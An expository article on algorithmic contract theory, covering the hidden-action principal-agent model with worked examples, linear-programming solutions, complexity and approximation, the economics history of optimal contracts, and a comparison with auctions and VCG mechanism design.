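# Algorithmic Contract Theory and Its Comparison with Auctions and Mechanism Design

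## The principal-agent model and the vocabulary of algorithms

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work when the payer cannot see the effort behind it. Algorithmic contract theory applies computer science to the same problem, studying whether the best payment scheme can be computed in reasonable time and how much worse a simpler scheme performs. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) begins with a brand that hires a social media influencer to post sponsored content. The brand can count views and sales, but it cannot tell from them whether the influencer spent three days on the post or twenty minutes, because a careless post sometimes does well and a careful one sometimes does badly. The brand could pay a flat fee, per view or per sale, and each scheme gives the influencer a different incentive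 to work hard.

Economists call the party who delegates the task the principal ("she", by convention) and the party who does it the agent ("he"). The principal receives the reward and the agent bears the cost, but she observes only the outcome, not his action. This is the problem of hidden action, or moral hazard. It differs from the problem of hidden types, in which the agent knows something about himself, such as his costs, that the principal does not. Contract theory has little to do with smart contracts, which are programs, often on a blockchain, that automatically carry out an agreement whose terms have already been decided.

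### The hidden-action model

The agent chooses one of n actions, and action i costs him cᵢ ≥ 0. There are m possible outcomes, and outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ ≥ 0. If the agent takes action i, outcome j occurs with probability qᵢⱼ. Both parties know all of these numbers, but the principal never learns which action the agent took.

A contract is a list of payments (t₁, …, tₘ), one for each outcome. The payments cannot depend on the agent's action, since the principal does not see it. The principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he picks an action and bears its cost. Then the outcome occurs, and the principal collects the reward and pays the agent the amount listed for that outcome.

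Only expected values over the possible outcomes matter in what follows. Action i has expected reward Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼrⱼ and expected payment Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ. The agent's utility is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The payments cancel when these are added, leaving Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of the action. A contract therefore influences which action the agent chooses, which determines the welfare, and divides that welfare between the agent and the principal.

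Working with averages means assuming that both parties are risk neutral, so a sure payment of 1 is worth the same to them as a coin toss between 0 and 2. Many economists instead assume that the agent dislikes risk. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, take risk neutrality as the natural starting point for computer scientists, partly because earlier work combining economics and computing relied on it heavily. They also assume limited liability, which requires every tⱼ to be at least zero, so the agent never pays the principal.

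Given a contract, the agent takes the action that gives him the highest utility. An action is incentive compatible if no other action gives him higher utility. The model also includes an action with zero cost. Since payments are never negative, this action guarantees the agent a utility of at least zero, so he has no reason to reject the contract.

### Three actions, three outcomes

Dütting and colleagues illustrate the model with a small example. For the influencer, its three actions might be no work, a quick post and a careful post, and its outcomes might be no sales, a few sales and many sales.

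| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 7 | Cost | Expected reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The entries under the three rewards are probabilities. The expected reward of action 2 is ½·1 + ½·7 = 4, and that of action 3 is ⅙·1 + ⅚·7 = 6. Subtracting the costs gives the welfare figures 0, 3 and 4. If the principal receives the reward of 1, she has reason to suspect action 2, which produces that outcome three times as often as action 3, but she cannot be certain.

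A flat fee fails here. If the principal pays 2 whatever the outcome, the agent keeps 2 under action 1, 1 under action 2 and nothing under action 3, so he does no work and she loses 2.

If the payments are (0, 1, 3), the expected payments for the three actions are 0, ½·1 + ½·3 = 2, and ⅙·1 + ⅚·3 = 8/3. After costs the agent has 0, 1 or 2/3, so he chooses action 2, and the principal gets 4 − 2 = 2. She would have preferred action 3, which would have left her 6 − 8/3 = 10/3 under the same payments. Moving from action 2 to action 3 would cost the agent 1 more but raise his expected payment by only 2/3, because the chance of the best outcome would rise from ½ to ⅚ and that outcome pays only 2 more than the middle one.

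If the principal drops the payment for the middle outcome and offers (0, 0, 3), moving from action 2 to action 3 raises the agent's expected payment by a third of 3, which equals the extra cost of effort. Both actions now leave him 0.5, but the principal gets 2.5 from action 2 and 3.5 from action 3. The model therefore needs a rule for ties, and the standard one is that the agent breaks them in the principal's favour. This assumption matters little, because raising the payment from 3 to 3.03 makes the agent strictly prefer action 3 (0.525 against 0.515) and lowers the principal's utility only from 3.5 to 3.475.

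The same example shows why the model needs limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 4, the highest welfare available, and let him keep whatever reward results. The equivalent contract has payments of (−4, −3, 3). The agent would take action 3, earn 6 on average, pay 4 for the project, bear an effort cost of 2, and break even. The principal would receive the entire welfare, and the incentive problem would disappear. Dütting and colleagues point out that this solution ignores the asymmetry between the parties, because the principal usually has more money and is better placed to bear the risk. For example, an influencer is unlikely to pay a brand for the right to advertise its shoes.

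### Fast algorithms, hard problems and approximation

The example is small enough to solve by hand, but for larger problems it matters how the work grows with the size of the problem. A contract problem with n actions and m outcomes consists of about nm numbers. If each has up to k binary digits, the input has length of order nmk. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of basic steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n, m and k, such as n²mk. It is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is also bounded by a polynomial in n and m alone, however long the numbers are. Theorists consider polynomial-time algorithms efficient because of how their running time scales. Doubling n multiplies a running time of n² by four, while adding just one to n doubles a running time of 2ⁿ, which at n = 100 is a 31-digit number of steps.

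The literature also uses three symbols to describe growth rates. O(g) stands for a quantity that grows no faster than g, Ω(g) for one that grows at least as fast, and Θ(g) for one that grows at the same rate, all up to constant factors. An O(1) quantity therefore stays below a fixed constant however large the problem becomes.

For many problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity. The problem is to find 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding one is much faster than trying all groups of that size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of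 problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of problems in NP, including this one, are so closely related that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Proving a contract problem NP-hard therefore shows that no efficient algorithm solves it exactly unless P = NP. Most experts doubt that P = NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances. As Computational Complexity notes, even if P ≠ NP, programs could do perfectly well on the instances people care about.

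When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still guarantee a solution close to it. In *Combinatorial Contract Design*, Feldman (2025) uses the convention that an algorithm has approximation ratio ρ ≥ 1 if its solution is always worth at least 1/ρ of the optimum. If a principal's best contract would earn her 10, an algorithm with ratio 2 finds one that earns her at least 5. An O(1)-approximation has a ratio that stays below some constant however large the problem is.

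Some problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), which takes any accuracy ε > 0 and returns a solution within a factor 1 + ε of the best, in time polynomial in the input size n for each fixed ε. In a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), the time is also polynomial in 1/ε. A running time of n^(1/ε) or n²/ε qualifies for a PTAS, but only n²/ε qualifies for an FPTAS. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 10²⁰ steps and the second 100,000. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises these to 10²⁰⁰ and one million.

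### Rewards that depend on sets

The basic model is computationally easy, since the principal can find her best contract by solving one linear program per action. The problem gets harder when the agent can choose any subset of n tasks, or the principal can choose any subset of n agents to put to work. Suppose the project either succeeds or fails, and a reward function f gives the probability of success f(S) for every set S of tasks or agents. A full table of f has 2ⁿ entries, more than a million billion when n is 50, so just reading it would take time exponential in n.

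Theorists therefore treat f as a black box, or oracle, and count the queries an algorithm makes to it. A value query takes a set S and returns f(S). A demand query takes a price pᵢ for each element and returns a set S that maximizes f(S) − Σ pᵢ, summed over the elements of S. The idea comes from auctions, where the answer is the bundle a buyer would choose at those prices. In a contract problem, the algorithm chooses the prices to get information about f, and nobody has to pay them. Demand queries are more powerful. Feldman notes that a polynomial number of them can replace a value query, but that for many natural kinds of function, no polynomial number of value queries can replace a demand query, under standard complexity assumptions. Some impossibility proofs depend only on how many queries an algorithm needs to learn enough about f, not on how fast it can compute, so they hold whether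 or not P = NP.

A problem's difficulty depends heavily on the shape of f. The usual assumptions are that f(∅) = 0 and that adding elements never lowers f. The marginal value of an element j given a set S, written f(j | S), is the amount that j adds, f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S). In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) studied bidders in auctions and arranged the functions whose parts do not gain value from one another into nested classes. Contract theorists have adopted these classes. The first five classes in the table are nested, each containing the one above it, and supermodular functions fall outside that order.

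| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | f(S) is the sum of fixed values of the elements | Two elements worth 1 and 2 alone, 3 together |
| Gross substitutes | Raising the prices of some elements never reduces the demand for the others | A set is worth as much as its best element |
| Submodular | f(j \| T) ≤ f(j \| S) whenever T contains S but not j | Elements worth 2, 2 and 4, with every total capped at 4 |
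| XOS | f is the maximum of several additive functions | Any one or two of three elements worth 2, all three worth 3 |
| Subadditive | f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T) | Any one of three elements worth 2, any two 3, all three 5 |
| Supermodular | f(j \| T) ≥ f(j \| S) whenever T contains S but not j | Two elements worth 0 alone, 1 together |

Dividing these values by a large enough constant turns them into probabilities without changing the class. The submodular, XOS and subadditive examples come from Lehmann and colleagues, who chose each to fall just outside the next narrower class.

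The capped function is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, but it is not gross substitutes. At prices 0, 1 and 2, the best set consists of the first two elements, which are worth 4 together and have a total price of 1. If the price of the first element rises to 2, the best set becomes the third element alone, so the second element drops out even though its own price has not changed. Feldman defines gross substitutes by an equivalent test that does not use prices. The function must be submodular, and it must also satisfy a condition on any set S and any three elements outside it. There are three ways to add the marginal value of one element to the joint marginal value of the other two, and the largest of the three sums must occur at least twice. For the capped function, starting from the empty set, the sums are 8, 6 and 6, so the largest occurs only once and the function fails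 the test.

Gross substitutes functions are convenient because a greedy procedure answers every demand query. The procedure keeps adding the element with the largest marginal value net of its price, and stops when no addition brings a gain. It works at all prices only for functions in this class. For example, when applied to the capped function at prices ½, 1 and 2, it takes the third element for a net value of 2 and stops, although the first two elements together have a net value of 2.5. Lehmann and colleagues showed that with three or more elements, the class has zero volume in the space of all functions on sets, whereas the submodular functions have positive volume.

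XOS is short for "XOR of ORs of singletons", a language for writing bids. The XOS example in the table is the maximum of four additive functions. Three of them each give 2 to a different element and nothing to the others, and the fourth gives 1 to every element. The example is not submodular, because the second element adds nothing and the third adds 1. The subadditive example is not XOS, because an additive function that reaches 5 on all three elements must give some pair at least 10/3, and a pair is worth only 3. The subadditive example also contains a complementarity, which subadditivity allows. Once one element is in the set, either of the others adds 1, but the two together add 3.

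Supermodular functions describe complements, where each element adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. The last row gives the example of a surgeon and an anaesthetist, who can achieve nothing separately but can carry out a successful operation together. Only additive functions are both submodular and supermodular.

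## Optimal contracts in economics, 1973–1991

Economists worked on hidden action for about thirty years before computer scientists took it up. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016) traces the subject to a few papers of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross asked when a principal and an agent who share a risky return optimally will also agree on which risks to take. In a 1975 paper, James Mirrlees gave the first general analysis of how a principal can motivate an agent to work hard.

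### Why the principal cannot simply sell the project

If the principal sold the project to the agent, hidden action would be harmless, because the agent would keep the whole reward and owe the same price whatever he did. In the three-action example of the previous section, the price would be 4, and an agent who took action 3 would end up 1 ahead with probability 5/6 and 5 behind with probability 1/6, counting his effort. A risk-neutral agent with savings would accept this gamble, but an agent who dislikes risk would refuse it, and an agent without savings could not pay.

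Most of the early work assumed that the agent dislikes risk. In Holmström's version, he values a payment t at u(t), where u rises more and more slowly, and he accepts only if he does at least as well as he could elsewhere. Take u(t) = √t, and suppose a project succeeds with probability 5/6 if he works hard and 1/2 if he does not. Hard work lowers his utility by 2, slack work lowers it by 1, and he can get a utility of 1 elsewhere. If the principal could observe effort, she would pay a flat 9 for hard work, since √9 − 2 = 1. She cannot, so her payments have to give him a reason to work hard. Hard work lowers his utility by 1 more than slack work and raises the probability of success by 1/3, so √t must be at least 3 higher after a success than after a failure. The cheapest payments that meet this condition and that he will accept are 12.25 for a success and 0.25 for a failure. They average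 10.25 when he works hard, so hidden action costs the principal an extra 1.25, which compensates the agent for risk.

For two effort levels, Holmström characterizes the best payment t(x) for each result x by the equation

1/u′(t(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of x under high and low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants that depend on the agent's outside option and the incentive constraint. In the square-root example, λ is 6, μ is 2.5 and 1/u′(t) is 2√t. The formula gives 6 + 2.5(1 − 0.6) = 7 for a success and 6 + 2.5(1 − 3) = 1 for a failure, which yields the payments above. If μ were zero, the agent would get a flat wage of 9. Pay is therefore above the flat wage after results that are more likely under high effort, and below it after results that are more likely under low effort. Holmström calls this surprising because the principal designed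 the contract and already knows which effort it induces, so she has nothing to infer.

The equation also leads to the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* notes. An additional signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the result does not. Suppose a householder can make a burglary less likely but cannot influence how much a burglar takes. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss in full, because the size of the loss provides no further information about the householder's precautions.

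The other version of the theory keeps the agent risk neutral but gives him limited liability. Robert Innes analysed it in 1990, adding the restriction that the principal never pays out more than the project earns. If higher earnings are always stronger evidence of effort, the best contract gives the agent everything when earnings pass a threshold and nothing otherwise. If the principal's own return must also never fall as earnings rise, the best contract is debt, under which she collects the earnings up to a fixed sum and he keeps the excess. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) fully characterizes the optimal contracts for risk-neutral agents with limited liability, using a ratio that measures the return to incentives in each random state. Debt is optimal when the ratio rises with the state, and a capped bonus is optimal when it falls.

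### The cheapest contract for one action

The model of the previous section has limited liability but no ceiling on payments. The method for solving it goes back to *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983), which fixes an action, finds the cheapest way to induce it, and then compares the actions. Earlier economists had let effort vary continuously and required only that the agent be at a stationary point, where small changes in effort bring him no gain. Mirrlees showed that this is generally invalid, because the agent may prefer a very different level of effort. For a risk-averse agent with separable utility, as in Holmström's model, finding the cheapest contract is a convex program. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, it is a linear program, because the objective and all the constraints are linear in the payments.

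The program for action i minimizes the expected payment Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ subject to

Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

To get the agent to choose action 3 in the running example, the principal minimizes the expected payment ⅙t₂ + ⅚t₃. The agent prefers action 3 to action 2 if ⅙t₂ + ⅚t₃ − 2 ≥ ½t₂ + ½t₃ − 1, which simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3. He prefers it to action 1 if ⅙t₂ + ⅚t₃ − 2 ≥ t₁. Setting t₁ and t₂ to zero and t₃ to 3 satisfies both conditions, and the expected payment is 2.5.

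The dual program proves that no contract does better. Every linear program has a dual, whose variables are weights on the constraints of the original. Here each alternative action k has a weight λₖ ≥ 0, and the dual maximizes Σₖ λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ) subject to Σₖ λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ qᵢⱼ for every outcome j. Any weights satisfying these constraints give a lower bound on the expected payment. For action 3, the best weights are 2.5 on action 2 and 0 on action 1. Multiplying the constraint ⅓t₃ − ⅓t₂ ≥ 1 by 2.5 gives ⅚t₃ ≥ 2.5 + ⅚t₂, so the expected payment is at least 2.5 under every contract that induces action 3. The weight of 2.5 also means that if action 3 cost the agent 0.1 more, the minimum expected payment would rise by 0.25.

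Solving the program for each of the three actions completes the example.

| Action to induce | A cheapest contract | Expected payment | Agent's utility | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The optimal contract is (0, 0, 3). It induces the most costly action, which also has the highest welfare, and leaves the agent a rent of 0.5. Without limited liability, the principal could recover this rent by charging the agent 0.5 after the middle outcome and paying him 2.5 after the best one, because the average payment to him would then equal his cost of 2.

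The method still works when the agent is indifferent between the selected action and another under the winning contract. If the principal would gain if he took the other action, the program for that action would have yielded a contract at least as good for her, and that action would have won the comparison.

Each program has m variables and n − 1 incentive constraints. Standard algorithms solve each one in polynomial time, so they can solve all n in polynomial time. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues listed as open whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists, a question unresolved for linear programming in general too. They also concluded that some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 outcomes, even if there are millions, because a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints.

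### Actions that no contract can induce

Suppose the agent in the example gains a fourth action, which costs 1.6 and leads to the rewards 1 and 7 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Its welfare is 5 − 1.6 = 3.4, more than that of action 2. However, tossing a coin between actions 2 and 3 produces the same outcome probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. Under any contract, the coin toss therefore earns the agent the same expected payment as action 4 at 0.1 less cost. At least one of actions 2 and 3 must then be better for him than action 4, so no contract can induce action 4.

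An action is implementable if some contract makes it at least as good for the agent as every other action. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991 that an action is implementable exactly when no mixture of the other actions gives the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost.

The coin-toss argument proves one direction, and duality proves the other. Dütting and colleagues replace the objective of the program for action i with the constant 0, so the program only tests whether any contract satisfies the constraints. The dual then maximizes Σₖ λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ) subject to Σₖ λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ 0 for every outcome j. Setting every λₖ to zero satisfies these conditions. By the duality theorem, either the original program has a solution or the dual objective has no upper limit.

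If a mixture of other actions has the same outcome probabilities as action i but costs less, its probabilities can serve as the weights. The left side of every condition is then zero, and the objective equals the saving in cost. Scaling up the weights scales up the objective by the same factor, so the objective has no upper limit and no contract implements action i. Conversely, if the objective has no upper limit, some weights make it positive. Dividing these weights by their sum gives a mixture that costs less than action i and makes every outcome at least as likely as action i does. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be identical.

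### The likelihood ratio

The optimal contract in the running example pays only for the best outcome because that outcome is the strongest evidence that the agent took action 3. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under the action the principal wants, divided by its probability under the alternative. With action 2 as the alternative to action 3, the ratio is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 for the middle outcome and (5/6)/(1/2) = 5/3 for the best one.

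The contract (0, 1, 4) illustrates why the ratio decides the matter. It also induces action 3, but its expected payment is 3.5. If the principal drops the payment of 1 for the middle outcome, the agent loses ⅙ on average under action 3, and raising the payment for the best outcome from 4 to 4.2 makes up the loss. Under action 2, the same change lowers his expected payment from 2.5 to 2.1. Action 3 is now more attractive relative to action 2 at no cost to the principal, so she can cut the payment for the best outcome until the agent is indifferent between the two actions, which happens at 3. Dütting and colleagues show that the argument works whenever the agent has two real actions and a zero-cost action that always leads to a zero-reward outcome that no other action can produce.

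When only one alternative action matters, the expected payment depends on two quantities. Let ℓ be the largest likelihood ratio and Δ the extra cost of the desired action. If the principal pays only for the outcome with ratio ℓ, her expected payment is Δ/(1 − 1/ℓ), provided that this also covers the agent's full cost. With Δ = 1 and ℓ = 5/3, the expected payment is 2.5, as before. If ℓ were only 1.1, it would be 11. The informativeness principle is weaker here than for risk-averse agents, because an extra signal saves the principal money only if it isolates an event with a likelihood ratio higher than ℓ.

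### Why these contracts trouble economists

An outcome determines the principal's reward and is also evidence of what the agent did. An optimal contract depends heavily on that evidence. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who can make no effort, some effort or a full effort.

| | Sells 0 | Sells 3 | Sells 9 | Sells 12 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
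| Some effort | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Full effort | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

If each sale is worth 1 to the principal, the contract (0, 0, 6, 0) is optimal. It pays 6 for nine sales and nothing for twelve, because twelve sales are equally likely under some effort and full effort, so the principal cannot use them to tell the two apart. The contract (0, 0, 4, 1) is also optimal, but every optimal contract pays less for twelve sales than for nine. The agent needs at least 3 more for nine sales than for three, and the expected payment is only 2, which leaves at most 1.5 for twelve sales. Under such a contract, a salesperson would rather stop at nine sales, or hide three of twelve. If the principal requires that pay never fall as sales rise, full effort costs her 3 instead of 2 and her utility drops from 9 to 8.

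Optimal contracts can also be extreme and fragile. *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) gives an example in which one outcome occurs with a small probability ε if the agent works and never otherwise. The optimal contract pays c/ε for that outcome, where c is the cost of working, and nothing for any other. With c = 1 and ε = 0.001, an agent who works receives 1,000 about once in a thousand times. The principal obtains the entire welfare, but only if she knows ε precisely. If ε is actually 0.0009, the expected payment is 0.9, which is less than the cost of working, so the agent stops working.

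Risk aversion does not solve the problem. In his lecture slides (Nobel Prize, 2018), Holmström says that optimal contracts are oversensitive to information and that the model is of limited use for predicting their shape. He cites an example by Mirrlees in which the principal nearly achieves the ideal result by punishing very rare failures very severely. Few employers write contracts like this, and many pay a plain commission.

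Economists responded by restricting the probabilities. The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) requires that, for any two actions, the probability of an outcome under the costlier action divided by its probability under the less costly one increases with the reward. Better outcomes are then always stronger evidence of more effort. MLRP implies that costlier actions are at least as likely to reach any given level of reward, but this condition does not imply MLRP. For example, the salesperson's full effort is at least as likely as some effort to reach each sales level, yet the likelihood ratio falls from infinity at nine sales to 1 at twelve.

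When the agent's only choices are to work or to shirk, and shirking has zero cost, the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) guarantees an optimal contract whose payments never fall as the outcome improves, because the best outcome has the highest likelihood ratio. An example from Dütting and Talgam-Cohen shows that MLRP does not guarantee such a contract when the agent has more than two actions.

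| Reward | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 2.2 |
| Optimal payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 2 | 0 | |

The principal wants action 3, because action 4 costs 0.2 more and adds only 0.1 to the expected reward. Large payments for the two best outcomes would lead the agent to choose action 4, so the principal pays the most for a reward of 5 and nothing for 5.2.

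Grossman and Hart showed that payments rise with rewards if MLRP and a second condition, the concavity of the distribution function (CDFP), both hold. If the cost of one action is a weighted average of the costs of two others, CDFP requires that action to be at least as likely to reach every reward level as the same weighted mixture of the other two. The example violates this because mixing action 2 with probability 1/6 and action 4 with probability 5/6 costs 2 on average, the same as action 3, but has a 52% chance of a reward of at least 5.1, compared with 25% for action 3. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen quote the economist Bernard Salanié as saying that CDFP "really has no clear economic interpretation". They note that payments also rise with rewards if costlier actions always have higher welfare, but consider that assumption too strong as well.

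### The 1987 case for linear contracts

Bengt Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, sought to explain simple contracts by the agent's freedom to adjust his effort over time. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a yearly target has no reason to keep working once he has reached it or fallen hopelessly behind. Mirrlees's severe punishments have the same weakness, because an agent who no longer risks punishment can relax. Under a commission, one more sale is worth the same to the salesperson on every day of the year. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a rule for such a rich environment has to work well in many circumstances, so it cannot be a complicated function of the outcome.

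Their theorem assumes that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, so his attitude to a gamble does not depend on his wealth, and that he acts repeatedly while the principal keeps accounts that count each kind of observable event. The optimal payment is then a linear function of the final accounts. In the continuous-time version, the agent controls the average rate at which the accounts grow, and small random shocks constantly disturb them. The solution is the same as if he chose his effort once, the noise were normally distributed, and the principal could use only linear contracts.

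The best share is easy to calculate for a linear contract. Suppose output is effort e plus normal noise with variance σ², the contract pays a share α of output plus a fixed sum β, and effort costs the agent e²/2. An agent with risk aversion r values the contract at αe + β − e²/2 − rα²σ²/2, where the last term is the cost of bearing risk. He chooses e = α, so his and the principal's combined payoff is α − α²/2 − rα²σ²/2, which is largest at α = 1/(1 + rσ²). If rσ² = 1, he gets half of the output. If r = 0, he gets all of it and β is negative, so he in effect buys the project from the principal.

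Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, later obtained similarly tractable contracts without exponential utility or normal noise, by assuming that the agent observes each period's noise before he acts. Neither argument covers a single task with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability. In that model, linear contracts are optimal when the project either fails and earns nothing or succeeds and earns a fixed reward. Paying for failure only weakens the incentive to work, so the principal pays only for success, and any such payment is a share of the reward. With three or more outcomes, a linear contract can fall short of the optimum. A defence of linear contracts based on worst-case guarantees appeared only in 2015.

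## Why auctions got an algorithmic theory first, 1999–2018

By the early 1980s economists had working theories of both auctions and contracts. Roger Myerson published his optimal auction design in 1981, and Grossman and Hart published their method for finding optimal contracts in 1983. William Vickrey, who had analysed auctions in 1961, and James Mirrlees shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for work on incentives under asymmetric information (Novikov, 2026, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*).

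Theoretical computer scientists took up auctions in 1999 but did little work on contracts for another two decades. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2021) wrote that contracts had received "far less attention" from their community, although economists regarded the subject as equally important. In the outline of a 2019 conference tutorial, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen cited only seven works to show that research on contracting and delegation was gaining ground. The earliest was from 2010, and Moshe Babaioff was the first author of three of them.

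### Who knows what, and who moves first

Salanié's classification of incentive problems shows how close the two subjects are. It sorts encounters between an informed party and an uninformed one by whether the private information concerns who the informed party is (his type) or what he does (his action), and by which party moves first. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues adopt this scheme and match its cells to the names computer scientists use.

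| | Uninformed party moves first | Informed party moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden type | Adverse selection (mechanism design) | Bayesian persuasion (information design) |
| Hidden action | Moral hazard (contract design) | Not studied |

An auction belongs in the first cell because the seller does not know what the item is worth to each bidder and moves first by announcing the rules. In Bayesian persuasion the informed party moves first, as when a defence lawyer who knows whether her client is guilty decides how to present the case to a judge who does not. Contracts are in the same column as auctions because the principal announces the payments before the agent acts. Salanié finds it hard to imagine a real application for the fourth cell and knows of no paper that uses such a model.

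The table's labels are a convention, and some economists use "mechanism design" more broadly. Real problems can also fall into more than one category. An insurer, for example, may know neither how risky a driver is nor how carefully he drives. Models that combine hidden types with hidden actions came later. By 2019 computer scientists had studied both of the table's hidden-type problems extensively but had left out hidden action.

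### From network routes to combinatorial auctions

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen brought mechanism design into theoretical computer science with a 1999 conference paper, *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*. They had the internet in mind, where an algorithm runs on machines owned by many people, who will follow its instructions only if it suits them. One of their problems was to find the cheapest route for a message through a network. Only the owner of a link knows what it costs to use, and an owner who expects to be paid has a reason to exaggerate that cost. Nisan and Ronen made payments part of the algorithm's output and looked for payments that make honesty each owner's best choice.

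The founding paper came close to contract theory because its problem was delegating work rather than selling goods. The problem still belongs in the hidden-type row, because the owner of a link only reports a cost and doesn't choose how much effort to make.

Combinatorial auctions, in which bidders want bundles of items, came to dominate the new field. Suppose a magazine sells two advertising slots, one on the front cover and one on the back. Firm A wants both slots or nothing and values the pair at 10. Firm B wants only the front, which it values at 7, and firm C wants only the back, which it values at 6. Selling to B and C produces a welfare of 13, and selling to A produces 10.

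The magazine does not know these values, so it has to ask. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism collects bids, chooses the allocation x* with the highest total, and charges each bidder its externality, which is the loss that its presence causes the others. In symbols, bidder i pays

maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*),

where vⱼ(x) is what bidder j says allocation x is worth to it. Without B, the best the magazine could do for the others is to sell both slots to A for a welfare of 10. With B present, the others get 6, all of it C's. B therefore pays 10 − 6 = 4. By the same reasoning C pays 10 − 7 = 3, and A pays nothing.

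B does best by bidding honestly. Its gain is 7 − 4 = 3, which equals the total welfare of 13 minus 10, and B cannot influence the 10. B therefore wants the magazine to choose the allocation with the highest true welfare, and an honest bid leads the magazine to it. This holds whatever the other firms bid. The argument does not cover revenue, and the magazine collects only 7, although A would have paid up to 10.

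### What VCG costs to compute

With two slots and three firms, anyone can find the best allocation by inspection. In general the problem is NP-hard, as *A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2016) points out. VCG requires solving it once with all the bidders and then once more for each winner, with that winner left out.

The Facebook problem from the introduction to complexity shows why choosing the winning bids in a combinatorial auction is hard. To turn the problem into an auction, we create one item for every pair of people on Facebook who are not friends, and each person bids 1 for the bundle of all items whose pair includes them. Two bids conflict exactly when the two people are not friends, so the auctioneer can accept 300 bids only if those 300 people are all friends with one another. A fast method for choosing the winning bids would therefore also solve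 the Facebook problem.

Computer scientists usually respond to an NP-hard problem with an approximation algorithm, but combining one with VCG payments can remove the incentive to bid honestly. Suppose the magazine uses a fast greedy rule that accepts bids from highest to lowest, skipping any for a slot already taken. If the firms bid honestly, A wins both slots. Without A, the rule would have served B and C for a total of 13, so the VCG formula charges A 13 for slots that it values at 10. A would do better to bid 1 and lose. B also gains by lying. If it bids 11, the rule serves B and then C, and B pays 4 for a slot that it values at 7.

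*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011), also by Nisan and Ronen, proves that this problem extends beyond one bad rule. If a truthful auction uses VCG payments but does not always find the optimal allocation, then it is not "reasonable", which roughly means that it sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it. Unless P = NP, every truthful VCG-based auction that runs in polynomial time has this defect.

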